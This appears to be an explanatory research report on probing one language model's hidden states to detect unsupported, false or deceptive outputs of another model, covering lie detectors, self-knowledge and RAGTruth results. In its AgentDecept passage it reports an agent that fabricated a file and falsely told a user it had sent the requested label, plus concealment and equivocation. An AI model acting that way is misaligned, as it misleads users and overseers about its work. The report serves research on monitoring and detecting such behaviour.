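# When one model's internals can judge another model's outputs

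## What does it mean to judge a text by another model's internals?

A large language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next word is. In doing so it produces many intermediate numbers, called its internals, which researchers have learned to use to predict whether the text is true, faithful to a source or honest. They usually inspect the model that wrote the text, but they can also have a second model process the finished text and use that model's internals to score it. In this report, the generator is the model that wrote the text, and the reader is the model that processes it afterwards (also called an observer, a proxy or an analyzer). This approach is attractive mainly because a reader needs only the generator's output, and many widely used models are closed, meaning that their makers sell access to the output but keep the model itself private.

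*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used the internals of Qwen2.5 14B, an open-weight model, to judge responses from GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has never published. GPT-4 had written 450 responses from supplied source material, and human annotators had marked everything the source did not support. Qwen processed each source, question and response together as plain text, in a single pass and without generating any text. A small classifier then used Qwen's internal values from halfway through the computation to estimate the probability that the response contained something unsupported. The annotators had found unsupported content in 42 of the 450 responses. When one of those 42 and one fully supported response were picked at random, the classifier gave the one with unsupported content a higher probability about 81% of the time.

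### What a reader computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in Qwen2.5 14B. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block transforms the information gathered at the current token, and both add their output to the vector. A token's hidden state after a given layer, also called an activation, is its starting vector plus the outputs of every block so far (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). Because attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens, the hidden state at the last token of an answer can carry information about the whole answer, while the one at the first token carries almost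 none.

Attention weights are another internal signal. Each layer has several attention heads, and for each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one over that token and those before it. For each head, one can measure how much of the weight from an answer's tokens falls on the source document, and whether that weight is spread out or concentrated on a few tokens.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It generates text by picking each next token from this distribution. When the model reads existing text, we can look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Low probabilities throughout mean that the model predicted the text poorly, and perplexity is the usual way to summarize this in one number.

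*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) combines nearly all of this in one system, with seven readers of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its features include attention to the source, the size of the hidden states and of the feed-forward outputs, perplexity, and the predictions the reader would make if it stopped a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through its layers. The system also uses word overlap with the source, answer length and the output of a separate hallucination detector, so its final score is not based only on internals.

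All these numbers come from a single forward pass, one run of the model over a given text. The pass gives the same hidden states the model would have had if it had written the same tokens after the same prompt. A model reading another model's text lacks the generator's weights and often part of the generator's context, such as instructions or reasoning not included in the text.

### From a hidden state to a score

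A hidden state means nothing to a human eye. The standard tool for getting a score out of it is a linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of the same length, and w·h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The number b is added to that sum, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. If w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5, and if it is 2, p is about 0.88. The vector w gives a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far the text's hidden state lies along it.

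To train the probe, researchers collect texts with known labels (say 1 for unsupported, 0 for supported), run the reader over each one, store h, and then adjust w and b to bring p as close as possible to the labels. The reader's own weights stay frozen. Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090 labelled responses and averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each response. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each token and takes the highest score within a name, date or citation, which also shows where the error is.

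The probe is kept linear because a deeper classifier might work out the answer by itself, so its success would tell us little about what the reader's hidden states contain. But even a linear probe has thousands of adjustable weights and can memorize its training data. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe, using all 5,120 dimensions of Qwen2.5 14B and default settings, ranked its training responses almost perfectly, but on new ones it correctly ranked the bad response above the good one only 80% of the time. Restricting it to 512 dimensions raised that to 89%, and stronger penalties on large weights worked about as well.

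The alternative is to ask the reader in words whether the text is all right and use only its stated answer. This is called a prompted judge. Rathmayr and colleagues compared the two methods on the same four readers, asking each whether any part of the response lacked support and taking the probability of "Yes" as the judge's score. The judges rated a bad response more likely to lack support than a good one between 42% and 73% of the time, and the probes did so between 88% and 89% of the time. This gap probably overstates the advantage of using internals, because the probes had learned from fifteen thousand labelled examples, while the judges had no examples and a single untuned prompt, which did worse than chance on one reader. Larger judges can do far better on other tasks. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that simple prompting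 of Qwen3-235B separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly, and that models generally did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked "did you lie?".

### Three meanings of "cross-model"

Papers use the word for quite different experiments. In the GPT-4 case it means that a reader judges text it did not write. Obeso and colleagues tested this among five open models: they trained a probe on each model with that model's own text, then ran it on text from the other four. Performance typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (These probes came with small trainable adapters inside the reader, so they were not purely linear.)

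"Cross-model" can also mean that a probe is trained on one generator's text and tested on another's, while the hidden states come from the same model throughout. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on Mistral-Small-24B's hidden states using text by Llama-3.1-8B, and it performed at most 0.02 worse than a probe trained on Mistral's own text. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe had seen other GPT-4 responses in training, so they also needed to test it on a generator it hadn't seen. When they left one generator out and refitted the probe, performance fell by no more than about 0.02.

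A probe can also be moved from one model's activation space to another's. It can't be reused directly, because the two models' hidden states differ in length and their coordinates do not correspond. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fitted a linear map between the hidden states of two models on neutral text and used it to move the probe. The transplanted probe kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.96, a transplant that keeps 85% of the 0.46 above chance scores about 0.89. These percentages somewhat overstate the method's success, because scores bunch up near the ceiling. On a measure without a ceiling, the transplanted probe kept 65–79%. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) had earlier moved probes between two small models of one family.

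Moving a probe from one model to another saves labelling work. For someone who has to check a closed model, the important case is using one model's internals to judge text that another model wrote. The choice of training data matters because it may not include text from the models that need checking in the future.

### Unsupported, false, lying, misleading

Papers use "hallucination" both for claims that a supplied source doesn't support and for claims that are false, so it matters which kind a score is meant to detect. If a user supplies a newspaper article that says a bridge opened in 1932, and it actually opened in 1931, the answer "1931" is true but unsupported, while "1932" is supported but false. Rathmayr and colleagues look for unsupported claims, which the model reading the text can in principle find by comparing two parts of what it has just processed. Obeso and colleagues look for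 names, dates and citations that a web search fails to confirm, and for these the model can rely only on what it learned in training.

Suppose the generator represents 1931 as the right year but writes "1932" under pressure from its instructions. That is a lie, because the statement contradicts what the generator represents as true. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, and Hopkins and colleagues also require that the statement be false, which is easier to check than what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might have come to represent the sky as green, or might have learned to say so without believing it. Hopkins and colleagues asked the question neutrally first, then under pressure, and looked for contradictions. When they then had GPT-5 review the candidate lies, about a quarter of the labels changed.

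One can avoid having to establish what a model believes by comparing its report with a record of what happened. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday errands in simulated apps. One agent had to forward a return label but found the attachment unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. Zhang and colleagues count this as falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts. They also count equivocation, evasive wording about a problem the agent had observed, and concealment, the omission of a known material fact from a report that implies completeness. None of these labels depends on intent. Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts to an open-weight reader model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a separate probe for each kind. A detector that checks only assertions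 for lies would miss much of the concealment, since an agent can hide facts without stating anything false.

### How to grade a detector

Most results in this field are reported as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or just AUC). Here, it is the fraction of pairs of one bad and one good answer in which the detector gives the bad answer the higher score. Suppose a detector gives three bad answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three good answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine such pairs. The bad answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three good ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two. That makes seven pairs out of nine, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

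AUROC measures only ranking, so acting on the scores also requires choosing a threshold. At 0.5, this detector flags two of the three bad answers (67% recall) and one of the three good ones (a 33% false positive rate). Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises recall to 100% without changing the false positive rate. Raising it to 0.8 eliminates false positives but reduces recall to 33%.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when bad responses are rare. The best probes of Obeso and colleagues have an AUROC of around 0.9 on long answers, and at a false positive rate of 10% they catch about 70% of the fabricated items. As an illustration, if those rates held for 1,000 GPT-4 responses of which 93 were bad, the share in the opening example, the detector would flag 65 bad responses and 91 good ones.

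Pooling responses from different generators can also inflate a probe's measured performance. The Rathmayr study used responses from six generators with error rates from 9% to 56%, so a probe can do better in the pooled ranking just by giving the weaker generators' responses higher scores. The study's best probe reaches 0.894 on the pooled responses and averages 0.857 within each generator.

### Where the idea came from

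*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces probes to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of two vision networks. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used the technique to detect truth in language models and called their method SAPLMA. They assembled 6,084 short statements on six topics, half true and half false by design, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", and fed them to two open models. They trained a small neural network (not a linear probe) on the hidden states from five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether statements were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

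Despite the paper's title, both models only read these statements and wrote none of them. Azaria and Mitchell also tested 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. The classifier got only 56–64% of them right, depending on the layer, or up to 71% with a better threshold. GPT-4 got 84% when asked in words about the same sentences. These sentences were messier than the training statements, so the classifier's low accuracy is only weak evidence that a model's own text is harder to judge. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that such probes fail on even basic features of language like negation, which suggests that the probes had partly learned something that only correlates with truth.

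Researchers then began to probe models on their own answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models answer freely and probed each one's own hidden states, a method we can call a self-probe. The signal of whether an answer was correct was strongest at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe at those tokens on Mistral-7b-instruct reached an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.75 for the model's token probabilities and 0.74 for asking the model. Self-probes became so common that Rathmayr and colleagues, writing in October 2026, knew of no earlier work that probed a separate model. However, Obeso and colleagues had run their probes on other models' text a year before.

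## What can a reader know about a text it did not write?

A reader can use only the text it processes and what it learned in training, so the same text always gives it the same hidden states. Suppose two generators receive the same prompt and both write "The bridge opened in 1932", but only one represents 1932 as the right year. The reader produces identical hidden states for the honest answer and the lie, and any probe on those states gives both answers the same score. A larger reader or a better probe wouldn't help, because the two texts are identical.

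### The information limit

This is a special case of a general result in information theory. Let X be the text and Y the label we want to predict. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain Y is before anyone sees the text, and it equals one bit when two labels are equally common. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains on average after seeing the text. The difference is the mutual information between text and label:

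I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The reader computes its hidden state h(X) from the text alone. By the data-processing inequality, a computation like this can lose information about Y but cannot add any:

I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, reveal no more about a word's part of speech than the sentence itself does. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, which is nearly certain, the hidden states hold exactly as much information as the sentence. By this measure, running a model over a text adds no information.

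That sounds absurd, and the reason is that mutual information assumes an ideal observer, who has unlimited computing power and already knows how texts relate to labels. For that observer, the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" is enough to settle whether it is true. A linear probe on the raw letters would get nowhere. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal observer with a limited set of classifiers, V, and defined the usable information in X as

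I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

A classifier's penalty on a text is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty any classifier in V can reach given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. Suppose V contains only linear probes and half the texts are true. Without X, the best probe gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its penalty is 1 bit per text. If the best probe on the reader's hidden states gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time, the penalty falls to about 0.15 bits, so the hidden states hold about 0.85 bits of usable information.

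Computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds all the information in the original but is useless to a person who can't decrypt it. A reader's weights act as the key. They store facts and language skills from training, and the forward pass uses them to turn the text into numbers from which a simple classifier can get the answer. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, such features only make existing information easier to use.

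The distinction also affects how simple a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues recommended the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of mutual information. Preferring linear probes makes sense if one wants to measure usable information instead.

### What the generator has and the reader lacks

The same limit applies to the generator's own hidden states, because anyone with its weights can recover them from its full context (instructions, question, reasoning and answer). The generator's internals could therefore have an advantage in only two ways.

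The reader may not see the whole context. If a company instructs its chatbot never to mention a product recall, and the reader sees only a customer's question and the chatbot's reply, the reader is missing information that no computation can recover. Showing the reader the instructions supplies that information.

The label may also depend on the generator's weights, for example when the question is whether the generator believes what it wrote. The reader doesn't have those weights, and giving it more text does not make up for that. At best, it can learn from labelled examples how this generator, or others like it, tends to behave.

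Privileged knowledge is information about a model's output that its own internals hold and an outside model's internals do not. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that would suit this definition well, because it measures what one representation adds to a baseline. Here, one would train a probe on the reader's hidden states and another on the reader's and generator's together, then measure how much better the second performs. Most studies instead compare a self-probe with a cross-model probe, which uses only the reader's hidden states. This test is cruder because two probes can score equally well while relying on different information.

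### Labels that depend on the text, the world or the generator

Whether a source supports an answer depends only on the text, provided the reader sees both. The generator's weights are irrelevant.

Whether an answer is true depends on the world, which neither model can check directly. Having written the answer therefore gives the generator no advantage in judging its truth, and a reader that learned more in training may judge it more accurately.

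Whether the generator believes its answer depends on the generator's internal state. The reader has to infer that belief from traces in the text, such as hedged wording, or from any resemblance between the two models.

We would therefore expect readers to do best at detecting unsupported claims, less well at detecting false ones, and worst at detecting lies. This order may not always hold. A clumsy lie may well be easier to spot than a subtle misreading of a forty-page contract, and a dataset of lies may contain giveaways that have nothing to do with what the writer believed.

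Many experiments use a label that doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, namely whether a model will answer a question correctly. Before the model answers, the label depends on both the facts and what the model will write. Once the answer is written, the label depends only on whether that answer is true, and the generator's weights no longer matter. This difference is easy to miss when comparing studies, and it explains some of their apparent conflicts.

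### Predicting what a model will do

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known evidence for privileged knowledge in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about properties of answers they had not yet given. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if the prompt were "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would continue with "Fuji" should say "u". The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour.

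Binder and colleagues found that, on kinds of prompt new to both models, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. This was not because Llama is the stronger model, since GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). More data did not close the gap in predicting Llama, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

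Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently works out its answer in one part of the forward pass and then computes the property in a later part. An outside model doing the same would work out its own answer, say "Everest", and get the wrong letter. This two-step process would explain why the models failed on longer responses. They could not beat a constant guess when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, probably because one forward pass is too short to simulate a whole review. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer if a user challenged it. Its accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o.

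Critics doubt that introspection explains the result. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences in training data and built-in tendencies could alone make each of two models better at predicting itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reply to Binder and colleagues in which models better predicted models more similar to themselves, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. If that is right, a reader closely related to the generator could recover much of the advantage, though it might also share the generator's mistakes.

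Later studies disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using claims about how each model would behave when its prompt changed, and the outside model did as well as the model itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found an advantage for one pair of models on one task, but elsewhere a stronger Qwen model could beat Llama at explaining Llama's behaviour. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families, even stronger ones. Part of this advantage may come from context the other models lacked, since only the model itself had seen its reasoning text. But Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, also showed the advantage.

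A reader of finished text can see the second character of the answer and does not have to predict it, unlike the models in Binder and colleagues' task. For overseers, the more relevant question is whether the generator's internals reveal more about the answer's quality.

### Predicting whether a model will be right

A reader can guess, without access to a model's internals, that it will correctly name the capital of France but may not correctly name the birthplace of a minor Victorian botanist. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how accurate such guesses can be. They ran questions through a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many facts, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The encoder had no access to LLaMA's internals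 or its answers. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

The highest figure came from ParaRel, where LLaMA's success rate varied sharply by subject area, so the classifier could do well by learning which subjects LLaMA was weak in. When Seo and colleagues tested on subject areas absent from training, the encoder's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58. The AUROC of a probe on LLaMA's own hidden states also fell, from 0.89 to 0.70. The probe's lead over the encoder grew from 0.06 to 0.13, and Seo and colleagues attribute this lead to self-awareness. That conclusion seems premature, because an 8-billion-parameter model also understands questions better and knows more than a tiny encoder. Another model of the same size might have matched the probe.

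Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made the fairer comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each of the two would answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, correctly. The score was the probability the predictor gave to the word "yes". (This is closer to a trained judge than to a linear probe.) In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the response. These are the AUROCs:

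| Predictor and target | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama predicts Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Given only the question, Llama had no advantage over Qwen in predicting whether its own answers would be correct. Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Qwen's correctness, but it was also marginally better at predicting Llama's, so it may simply be the better predictor. Seeing Llama's response improved Qwen's predictions of Llama's correctness by 0.12, but improved Llama's own predictions by only 0.04. Xiao and colleagues attribute this difference to Qwen's greater knowledge, as it scores 83.5% on the exam and Llama scores 78.3%. Another reason is probably that a model that has picked a wrong answer is prone to judge that answer correct when it sees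 it again.

Xiao and colleagues then trained one small predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. It beat predictors trained on a single model's record by an average of 0.04 in AUROC. On Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data, it scored 0.876, against 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. It transferred less well to a new dataset. After training on the exam, it ranked answers to trivia questions well, but its probabilities were off by about ten percentage points on average until the researchers recalibrated them.

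Reducing each response to the bare answer letter lowered accuracy, so the wording had carried some of the signal. A response that opens with "I believe" may be less reliable than one that states the answer flatly. A reader can therefore detect some of the generator's uncertainty from the text.

### When models disagree

From results like these, Xiao and colleagues concluded that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that the usual test could not have found it. They describe a hidden state h as having two parts:

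h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public part holds features of the question that any model can extract, such as its topic, while the private part holds information specific to one model, such as whether it has retrieved the fact. The two are hard to separate because models tend to learn the same facts. If Llama's hidden state shows that Llama has retrieved the answer, Gemma has probably retrieved it too, so a cross-model probe can use Llama's private signal as a stand-in for Gemma's.

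Ashuach and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They recorded whether each model correctly answered questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K). The probes predicted whether a given model would be correct using only the hidden state at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer, without access to any answer. For each model, Ashuach and colleagues compared its self-probe with the best probe on an outside model, which could be either of the other two or an embedding model, which is built to represent text rather than generate it.

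Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all questions, but also tested them separately on those where one model was right and the other wrong. Training only on those questions would have let a cross-model probe succeed by learning to reverse the outside model's signal. The table gives the self-probe's lead in AUROC over the best outside probe, averaged over layers, with the range across datasets.

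| Model | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | Maths, all questions | Maths, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to +0.012 |
| Qwen | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

On the full sets of factual questions, only Gemma's self-probe had a lead. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, which suggests that Gemma has better representations in general. On questions where the models disagreed, all three self-probes had a statistically significant lead on all three factual datasets, which is hard to explain by one model having better representations. In mathematics, no self-probe had a lead in either test.

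The pattern mostly held up in further checks. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks gave the same result. When the larger Qwen-3-32B was added as a fourth model, its self-probe led by 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but had no lead on Mintaka. The larger model may have helped a great deal as an outside source on the arithmetic problems of GSM1K, where the best outside probe beat the smaller models' self-probes by 0.09 to 0.17 on the disagreements once Qwen-3-32B was among the candidates.

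The lead on factual questions was near zero in the early layers. It became reliably positive from about layers 10 to 15, a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model, and kept growing in later layers. This fits the idea that the lead comes from retrieving facts, which happens after the model has processed the words of the question. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on its structure, which any competent model can detect.

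The leads are small, and the self-probes did poorly on the disagreements. For Gemma on TriviaQA, where the lead was largest, the reported figures imply an AUROC, averaged over layers, of about 0.53 for the self-probe and 0.50 for the best outside probe. Averaging hides some of the signal, and the lead at the best layer was 0.08, but these results are still too weak for a useful error detector.

The disagreement test also penalizes outside probes by construction. If Llama and Gemma agree on 80% of questions, a cross-model probe that read Llama's correctness perfectly and used it to predict Gemma's would be right 80% of the time overall but wrong on every disagreement. Ashuach and colleagues consider the objection that disagreements are harder questions, and reply that difficulty should have hurt all the probes equally, whereas the outside probes lost more. But outside probes would lose more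 regardless of difficulty, because whatever they learned from the outside model's own success leads to wrong predictions when the models disagree. The test is good evidence that hidden states contain signals specific to one model, but weak evidence of how much an overseer would lose by using a different model on an ordinary mix of questions. The full test sets are a better measure of that loss, which was at most about 0.02.

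This largely reconciles Binder and colleagues' results with the studies of correctness. They deliberately chose models and prompts that produced different answers, so an outside model's own answer was a poor guide. When the task is to predict correctness, the outside model's own success is a good guide four times out of five, and privileged knowledge shows up only in the remaining fifth. As Xiao and colleagues found, a peer usually predicts a model's correctness about as well as the model itself does, and a stronger model often does better. But their more general claim, that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness, is too strong for factual questions.

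### Recall and truth

Even where a model has a private signal, that signal may not be about truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something. "Barack Obama" appears next to "Chicago" many times in the text language models are trained on. In their example, this association gives a true completion for the city where Obama studied and a false one for the city where he was born. In both cases the model retrieves a strong association with the name, and its internals look much the same.

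To test this, they had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual prompts, and it got 3,506 right. For each wrong answer, they blocked the attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as driven by an association with the subject. There were 1,406 of these errors and 7,381 others, in which the model had little to recall and produced something plausible. Self-probes separated the second group from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. For the errors driven by association, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.69, and the probability the model gave to its answer separated them from correct answers no better than chance.

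Some of this drop comes from the sorting, which picks out errors that resemble correct recall in how the model uses attention. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found the same resemblance when they corrupted the hidden states directly. An AUROC of 0.69 also means that the internals still carry some information about these errors. But the errors are a practical problem because they cluster on well-known subjects. They made up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and 1% of answers about those with the fewest.

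If Cheang and colleagues are right, much of the private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found reflects whether the generator had something to recall. Such a signal is useful for catching guesses but much less so for confident mistakes. A reader shown the sentence "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" relies on its own memory rather than the generator's, but both memories probably formed from much of the same text. The reader can catch the mistake only if it has learned that Obama was born in Honolulu well enough to outweigh his association with Chicago.

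## Can a reader's activations and attention show that an answer departs from its source?

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds a few relevant passages and places them in the prompt with the user's question, and the model is supposed to answer from them. This reduces errors but does not eliminate them, because the model can still misread a passage or add details from memory. A reader should do best at detecting these errors, because the source and the answer are enough to determine whether the answer departs from the source.

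### The RAGTruth benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It contains responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B, and three sizes of Llama 2 to the same 2,965 tasks. The models had to answer an everyday question using three passages, describe a restaurant or bar using a structured record and customer reviews, or summarize a news article. Two people independently marked the unsupported words in each of the 17,790 responses. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained any, and 78.8% of the time on which parts to mark. A third person reviewed the larger disagreements.

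The errors can be subtle. According to one source, 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model told the user to book between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures", which the annotators marked as a contradiction. Additions were more common than contradictions, and they counted as errors even when they were probably true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when its record has no payment information. Reading a blank field in a record as "no" also counted as an error. The label therefore means strictly "unsupported by the source", and it includes some conventions that a detector can learn only from examples.

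Error rates vary widely within the dataset. Overall, 43% of responses contain something unsupported, but the rate is 69% for business descriptions and 95% for those written by Llama-2-13B. On the questions alone, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports rates of 4.4% for GPT-4 and 51.2% for Llama-2-7B.

### A probe on averaged hidden states

Rathmayr and colleagues call their method the Grounding Probe. They run the reader once over the passages, question and response, and keep only the hidden states at the response's tokens. The hidden states at the passages' tokens can't distinguish a good response from a bad one, because they are the same whatever response follows.

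They then average the response's hidden states at one layer, which gives a single vector h of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, and compute

z = (h − μ) / σ

x = Wᵀz

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

The first line standardizes each entry of h using its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training responses. The matrix W then projects the result onto the 512 directions along which the training vectors vary most. Logistic regression fits the 513 parameters in w and b. The steps before the sigmoid are all linear, so they reduce to one dot product with h plus a constant.

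Averaging worked much better than probing a single token. In cross-validation on 5,000 training responses, it gave AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.803 across four readers, while a probe on the response's second-to-last token reached 0.632 to 0.703 at its best layer. An unsupported phrase can occur anywhere in a response, and a single position probably contains little information about it. As a check, a probe was also tested on the last token before the response. It scored 0.52, about chance, as expected when the reader has not yet processed any of the response.

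The best layers were just past the middle of each model. Using the final layer instead lowered performance by 0.054 to 0.078, perhaps because the last layers mostly serve to predict the next token. The search covered only the upper half of each model, so an earlier layer might do better.

Replacing the 512-direction limit with a well-chosen penalty on large weights improved AUROC by 0.006 to 0.010. Running the reader at the same numerical precision in training and in use matters more, since an accidental mismatch lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

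On RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses, the probe scored 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B, 0.884 with Qwen2.5 7B, 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. The largest reader is nearly five times the size of the smallest, but it raised the score by only 0.015 and took 198 milliseconds per response instead of 60.

### The probe against the reader's own verdict

The probes beat the same readers' prompted verdicts by at least 0.166 in AUROC, and Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden state carries information that the verdict does not. But only the probes were trained on RAGTruth's labels, and the verdicts came from a single untuned prompt that worked badly for some readers, such as the 3B model, which almost never answered "yes".

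A fairer comparison is with a model trained on the same labels to classify the text directly. LettuceDetect, a small text classifier, was trained on RAGTruth to mark unsupported words. Its larger version, with 396 million parameters, scores 0.864, only 0.030 below the best probe. Most of the gap between the probe and the prompt therefore probably comes from training on the labels.

Niu and colleagues had already found how much the labels help. They measured detectors by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged responses that are really bad:

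F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When prompted, GPT-4-turbo caught 97.9% of the bad responses, but fewer than half of its flags were correct, and its F1 was 63.4%. Llama-2-13B, a much weaker model, reached an F1 of 78.7% after fine-tuning on RAGTruth, and LettuceDetect scores 79.2%. Both are slightly above the best Grounding Probe, which scores 76.3% on the same test set when it flags every response with a probability over 0.5. The probe is better at ranking responses, but trained judges do at least as well at a fixed threshold. The probe's other advantage is that it needs almost no training once the hidden states are stored.

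It also makes different mistakes from LettuceDetect. On summaries the best probe scores 0.838 and LettuceDetect 0.746, while on business descriptions LettuceDetect leads by 0.897 to 0.880. A faithful business description tends to reuse the words of the record, so comparing wording works well there, but it works less well on summaries, which paraphrase. When Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the two scores, with a weight of 0.45 on LettuceDetect, AUROC rose to 0.924. They chose that weight on the test data. Equal weights would have given a nearly identical AUROC but lowered F1 from 82.0% to 80.4%.

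### One generator at a time

These are the AUROCs for each generator's 450 test responses, with Qwen2.5 14B as the reader:

| Generator | Responses with unsupported content | Probe | LettuceDetect | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 | 0.767 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.824 | 0.731 | 0.858 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.904 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.934 |
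| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 | 0.820 | 0.875 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.931 |
| Average of the six | | 0.857 | 0.826 | 0.896 |
| All responses pooled | 34.9% | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.924 |

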